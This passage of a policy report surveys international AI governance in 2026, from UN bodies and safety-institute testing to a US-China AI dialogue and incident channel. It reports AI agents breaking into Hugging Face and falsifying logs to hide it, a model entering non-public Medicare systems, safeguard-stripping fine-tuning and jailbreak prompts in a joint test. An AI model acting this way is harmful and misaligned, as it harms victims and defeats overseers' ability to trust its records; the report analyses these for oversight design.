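Like the panel, the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, although Guterres pointed out that armies use the same models and chips. An inspectorate with the same limit would have to stop wherever an owner said the work was military. A state could then hide a forbidden training run in a declared data centre by calling it military.

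The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Its co-chairs must consult governments on shared priorities for a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. The review takes place during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, so a monitoring system that has to last for decades could not depend on either as it stands.

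The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but the resolution was easy to accept because it required so little. In September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre.

### Institutes that test models

National AI safety institutes can produce their own evidence. Nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of these institutes in November 2024. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the network's work more precisely, since its members develop ways to test models and do not license them.

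In one joint exercise led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The tests covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Some prompts asked for help committing crimes, violating privacy or copying protected work, and others tried to bypass the model's safeguards. Another AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers.

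The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. A model that passes a safety test in one country may therefore be less safe in another, and two institutes could score the same answer differently. An international agreement that required models to pass a test would first need to settle how to translate and score it.

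The exercise also avoided the most difficult problem for an inspectorate because the model's weights were public. No company had to reveal a secret, and every institute could be sure it had the right model. A joint test of a closed frontier model would need either the developer's consent or a law compelling access, as well as a way to show that the tested model is the one in use.

Australia's institute shows how little power a member may have. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* reports that it has $29.9 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, and that no AI-specific law supports its advice. The developer Anthropic has agreed to joint safety evaluations with it, alongside the American, British and Japanese institutes. The institute has no explicit mandate to verify an international agreement, and its budget would not hire many engineers at the salaries quoted earlier for senior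 AI staff.

Scientific cooperation extends beyond the network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all writing in a personal capacity. The contributors want better tests for models that can tell when someone is testing them, and more secure equipment for evaluations, both of which an inspectorate would need.

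Rival companies can agree on such a list because it requires them to give up little. Bengio and colleagues note that research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. Inspection would involve those areas, so their agreement on the list is only weak evidence that the same companies would accept inspection.

### A European convention and a Chinese proposal

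The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The convention would place a legal duty on governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the UN bodies do not do. Countries that join would report to one another and set up their own oversight. But the convention creates no international inspectors, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

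China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home. The proposal emphasised coordinating national rules and helping developing countries to use AI. The organisation could provide a permanent forum in which China had a strong interest, and perhaps a channel for technical help. As Li described it, it would not carry out inspections, and the United States would probably not regard an organisation based in Shanghai as neutral.

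### What the calls of late 2026 ask for

Finland and Norway organised the leaders' appeal of 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by the Barbados summit two months later. The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory tests before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution with the power to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

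"Enabling verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or only publishing methods for others to use. The power to convene states is also limited, because someone would first have to test the model and report that it had crossed the threshold, and the governments would then have to agree on a response. The vague wording probably helped attract signatures, but governments would have to settle these points before an agency could inspect anything.

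The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. France has its own voluntary initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreement to its principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

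In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes his demand that it have "independent and credible oversight". According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, it would include:

- shared safety measures and clear standards
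- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that need it to apply the rules

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that each country would use the framework to build its own safety system, and that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to use comparable assessments and share lessons from serious incidents. Comparable results would help any later inspectorate, but under this plan the American and Chinese governments would still oversee their own developers.

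Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the work to meet the deadline he set will fall to his successor.

In September, AFP reported that a candidate for UN secretary-general had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The candidates include Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could have the power to inspect sites and report violations to the Security Council. But if it also copied the IAEA's voluntary agreements with nuclear-weapon states, its powers would be weakest in the two countries with the most frontier developers.

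Grossi came second in the latest straw poll, with nine votes encouraging him and four discouraging him, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). Analysts told the broadcaster that China and Russia were unlikely to back him because he was so closely aligned with Washington. Governments would have the same difficulty choosing the head of an AI inspectorate, since neither the United States nor China would want the other's favourite to control access to its data centres.

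### Geneva in June 2027

Governments have also met at AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These have mostly produced voluntary statements. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers to prepare a joint safety agenda for the summit and set clear red lines for frontier development. Middle powers are countries such as Japan, Brazil and South Korea that have economic or diplomatic influence but do not lead in frontier AI.

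The summit comes a month after the second Global Dialogue and about five months before Guterres's deadline. Governments could use it to agree on a text that the UN then adopts. But with so many meetings, they could also keep postponing the hard decisions.

### The case for the states that have the chips

The strongest argument for leaving control to the United States and China is that they have most of the computing capacity inspectors would check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that put roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. An agreement between the two could therefore cover around 90% of it. Two governments may also be able to decide faster than the 193 member states of the United Nations.

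But the countries that host the data centres also profit from them, and if failing an inspection would damage either government politically, both would be tempted to keep inspections weak. Other countries would bear many of the risks without knowing what the inspectors had found. Guterres made the broader objection in New Delhi, saying that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India (2026)).

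### What middle powers could do with their markets

LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on mandatory testing and independent audits. This would not need American or Chinese consent. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, of which $18 billion comes from countries that demand an audit. It would probably accept the audit rather than lose 30% of its sales. If most of those countries dropped the demand under pressure and only $1 billion was at stake, the developer could afford to leave the remaining markets. Each country's influence thus depends on whether the others keep their audit requirements.

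Some developers might welcome a common test. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for common testing standards when they briefed the UN Security Council in September. Others would resist one. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

The larger weakness is that a sales ban affects only what a company sells. A developer could use its most capable model for its own research, or supply it to its own country's army, and offer foreign customers a weaker one that passes the audit. Market access is therefore a promising way to make companies test their products, but it would do little to enforce a limit on training. Aguirre would go further and require companies to get a licence before developing a system as well as before releasing it. A middle power could refuse to buy from an unlicensed developer, but only the developer's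 own government could stop it from developing the system.

Middle powers could also serve as inspectors. The Lowy Institute essay argues that Australia would be a credible contributor because it has no frontier developers to protect and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. It also has 160 data centres where researchers could test monitoring equipment. The essay concedes that China would probably not see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States. Teams from several countries might reduce that problem.

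The essay's precedent is the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. The negotiations required consensus, which let a single state block the text, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it. This shows that a middle power can rescue a text. But the treaty is still not in force, because the Assembly could not make the remaining states ratify it.

### Countries that would be monitored without a say

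A register of AI chips would apply to every country that buys them, including those with no prospect of building a frontier model. Under MIRI's later draft, most of these countries would have no vote on the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at the November summit that small states often cannot contribute to rules that affect them. She supported making a laboratory pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and wanted a way to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. Both measures would give a small country some protection even before a global inspectorate exists, although a court judgment against a foreign company may be hard to enforce.

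Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 digital incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. But poorer countries may find problems that others miss. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African and Caribbean Creole languages. If only frontier states designed the tests, they might not look for those failures.

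Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on open-weight models could deepen this dependence. Only 30 countries hosted public cloud centres with the graphics processors that AI needs, according to research Gomes cites. Elsewhere, downloading an open-weight model is one of the few ways to use capable AI without sending data to a foreign provider. If governments restricted these models without offering an alternative, some users would turn to smuggled chips or unsupervised services, and inspectors would see less.

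Gomes acknowledges that open weights also make it easier to remove safeguards. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's paid service to weaken a model's safeguards with only ten training examples, for less than $0.20, so closed models are vulnerable too. But a company that runs a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the user, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The case for an alternative to restriction is therefore stronger than the case for leaving open models alone.

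Gomes proposes instead to put safeguards in the chips and create an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's. Countries could keep using open models while the chips recorded whether large computations followed the rules. This depends on hardware that is mostly unfinished and that older chips would lack. Access to the records would also matter. A poor country that let a foreign company's chips report on its computing would have reason to demand a vote in the body that received the reports.

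Poorer countries have some bargaining power because a data centre could be hidden almost anywhere. Inspectors would need customs records and permission to search even from countries that are far from developing the most advanced AI. Those countries could ask for affordable computing and training in return. Guterres has proposed a fund for this purpose with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung reports that the Barbados declaration names no donors.

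## The United States–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, the two countries whose data centres an inspectorate would most need to enter, have begun to talk about AI. So far the talks have produced a discussion forum and a promise to set up a warning channel, neither of which involves inspectors.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the two sides, according to a CCTV report on the Chinese commerce ministry's briefing (2026).

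China's commerce ministry describes the session as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials therefore discuss AI risks and negotiate tariffs. This gives the talks senior attention, but a trade dispute could interrupt them.

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments then announced a permanent dialogue and an incident channel, with the next exchange due in November. On 19 November the two presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. AI was only one of their subjects. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, oil shipping and farm exports.

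It is unclear whether the separate November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. By contrast, a new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the results the next day (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026).

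### What the two governments agreed

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House fact sheet on the September summit. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account. The two accounts agree on the dialogue and the channel, but American officials have since announced more than China has confirmed.

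| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | Agreed, and published by both |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Agreed, but with no published rules for using it |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Absent from the public summary | Announced by one side |
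| Human control | Bessent wants "human judgment firmly in command" | Xi wants AI to remain under human control | Similar aims, but no shared rule |
| Military use | Bessent says both leaders want humans involved | No mention of military limits | Announced by one side |

The names differ because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". If "super intelligence" were defined as in MIRI's draft treaty, the channel would cover only systems that nobody has built yet. The White House evidently means AI more broadly, but officials would need to agree on what the term covers before they could define an incident.

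Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Gilad Abiri likewise proposed in Caixin that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would be more useful for monitoring than a general discussion of risks, because it could lead to a requirement that somebody can check.

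The military claim is the least certain. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He gave a narrower version in the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a commander could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target.

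No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no military limits. It also says that in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more operations than that. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

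### Testing the channel on last summer's breaches

The channel might have to handle incidents like two that occurred in the summer of 2026. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reports.

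As well as carrying warnings from the responsible country, the channel needs to let the victim's government ask whether an attack came from the other country's AI and get an answer within a fixed number of hours. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the target had been a Chinese company, China would have known of the attack for days before the United States had anything to report, and a channel limited to warnings would have carried nothing during that time.

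The American government would also depend on the company to report an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to pass a report to the other side.

Experts have suggested different thresholds for reporting an incident. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

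| Event affecting the other country | Harm threshold | Access threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a company, as at Hugging Face | Only if the damage is serious | Report |
| A model enters closed parts of a statistics service but reads no personal records | No report | Report |
| An AI-driven cyberattack accidentally shuts down a hospital | Report | Report |
| An unreleased model evades its developer's controls but stays on the developer's computers | No report | No report |

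Only the last case could give a warning before any damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would count unexpected behaviour during AI research as an incident, alongside deliberate attacks that use AI. But reporting such behaviour would reveal what an unreleased model can do, so companies and governments would be most reluctant to do it.

A low threshold would produce more messages, many about minor events, but that need not be a problem. The United States and Russia exchanged about six notifications a day under New START. Regular traffic would also keep the staff at each end familiar with the procedure, whereas with a high threshold their first real message would come during an emergency.

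The channel also needs people to answer messages, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would need authority to contact senior officials at any hour. Neither government has said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes.

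The most difficult information to share is evidence that a breach was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could assure the other that it was not launching a deliberate attack. A denial alone would not help, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. Logs of the agents' actions might be more convincing, but sharing them could reveal the model's abilities and the security flaws it had used. The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify logs, which suggests that even an honest government might pass on a false record. Developers would need to keep logs where their agents could not alter them.

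The first message could contain less information, perhaps only when the breach began, which systems it affected and whether the developer had stopped it. Chan also expects any early exchange of technical information to leave out sensitive details. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

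### What happened to the military hotline in 2022

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in response. The two governments agreed to restore it only in November 2023 and have rarely used it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

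China thus closed the line when tension was high and a misunderstanding would have been especially dangerous. If it treated the AI channel the same way, the channel would work for accidents in calm periods but perhaps not during a crisis over Taiwan. A breach by American agents during such a crisis would look more like an attack, and without the channel Washington would have no agreed way to explain it.

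One episode does not prove that China would do this again. The military hotline was linked to the dispute over Taiwan, whereas the AI channel would also protect China against accidents involving American systems. The United States and Russia still exchange launch warnings, which shows that a narrow arrangement can survive very poor relations. Still, a separate agreement requiring technical agencies to keep answering each other's messages during other disputes would protect the AI channel better than its present place under the trade talks.

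The two armed forces also have a new group on crisis communication, which met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American side gave no details of any agreement.

### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers and increase scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. These are the rules that China most objects to. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the dialogue, and the National Security Council directed and wrote them, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

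China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened unspecified countermeasures, but it has held back so far. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that on 24 November it extended a pause on China's own export limits for gallium, germanium and antimony. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Florida in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

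The rules could substantially reduce China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling. If enforcement ended both and China could not replace them, it would have about 60% of the forecast amount. If its compute then grew 2.5 times a year, the recent worldwide rate for AI chip sales, China would make up the loss in about seven months. China's own growth could be slower, which would lengthen the delay.

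The restrictions could hinder monitoring. Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia and Singapore, which might admit American inspectors. If the companies replace those chips with Chinese-made ones at home, outsiders will find it harder to see how much compute they have and what they use it for.

Each government also suspects the other's motives. A China Daily editorial (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent says that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. A government receiving an incident report could see it as an excuse even if the sender meant it as an honest warning.

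Neither government's published account of the talks mentions slowing development. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to international regulation and to anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. He also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, without saying which. China has taken part in the dialogue, but its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's armed forces have their own reasons to continue developing AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that they want it to help commanders decide faster than their opponents.

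### A voluntary accord and a new Congress

The Trump administration has preferred to let American companies supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures could help a company find its own failures. But the accord is voluntary, so it cannot impose the reporting duty that Triolo considers necessary for the incident channel.

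Congress could pass a bill to create the channel. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November's elections, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down. If every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would also need the votes of 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican members of the House.

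Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract majorities that large, though he is less sure of them than of tighter export controls and stronger action against smuggling. He also suggests funding the government's AI testing centre through a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence budget. The centre might be able to provide technical staff for the channel.

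The election may therefore make the channel easier to run but worsen relations with China, because Beijing resents the measures with the clearest support. It does not bring a treaty much closer, since a treaty would need the consent of 67 senators and Congress cannot negotiate one for an unwilling president. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but Wiblin doubts that Congress yet has a veto-proof majority for rules strict enough to slow the race.

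Xi wants stable relations with the United States before he faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. That may help the dialogue survive the chip dispute, but it gives him no particular reason to accept inspections.

### Should the United States rely on its lead?

Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, export controls slow China down, better security stops it from stealing American models, and the United States does not have to trust an unfinished verification system. A lead might also make talks easier. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve them.

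Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve the American lead. Chan likewise considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

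These are strong arguments against expecting a treaty soon, but a lead protects a country only against a rival's systems, and the Hugging Face breach came from a leading American developer. A country can use its lead to test its models more carefully, but American companies may not do so while they compete with one another. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause, the lead would also leave little time for testing, and theft could eliminate even that. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights from American companies.

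Others want governments to have the option of slowing AI development together. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request was for the means to slow down, so a person could support it without wanting a pause today. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* presents such pacing as a task for verification technology.

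Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that would check an owner's claims by re-running calculations, as in the designs for declared data centres described earlier. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification equipment against a government-funded team that tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, so its results are more credible than a developer's own demonstration. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and neither project has shown that its equipment would work against a hostile state.

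The two strategies overlap. Both need secure model weights, because a pause would achieve little if someone could steal a dangerous model and run it elsewhere. Verification could also make export controls more selective. If a data centre in Malaysia could prove that its Chinese customers were only running existing models, the United States might allow them to rent chips that it would otherwise deny them. Wiblin, who wants a slowdown, supports tighter controls because he thinks they would strengthen the American position in any treaty negotiations.

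Relying on an American lead and seeking mutual restraint conflict over how to use the American advantage. China would gain little from a treaty if the United States kept its controls in place after signing, so Washington would probably have to relax some of them in return for inspections. Supporters of relying on a lead would see that as giving away the main source of American security. Supporters of mutual restraint can reply that the advantage is worth most in a negotiation while it lasts, and that work on verification tools should start early because some are still years away.
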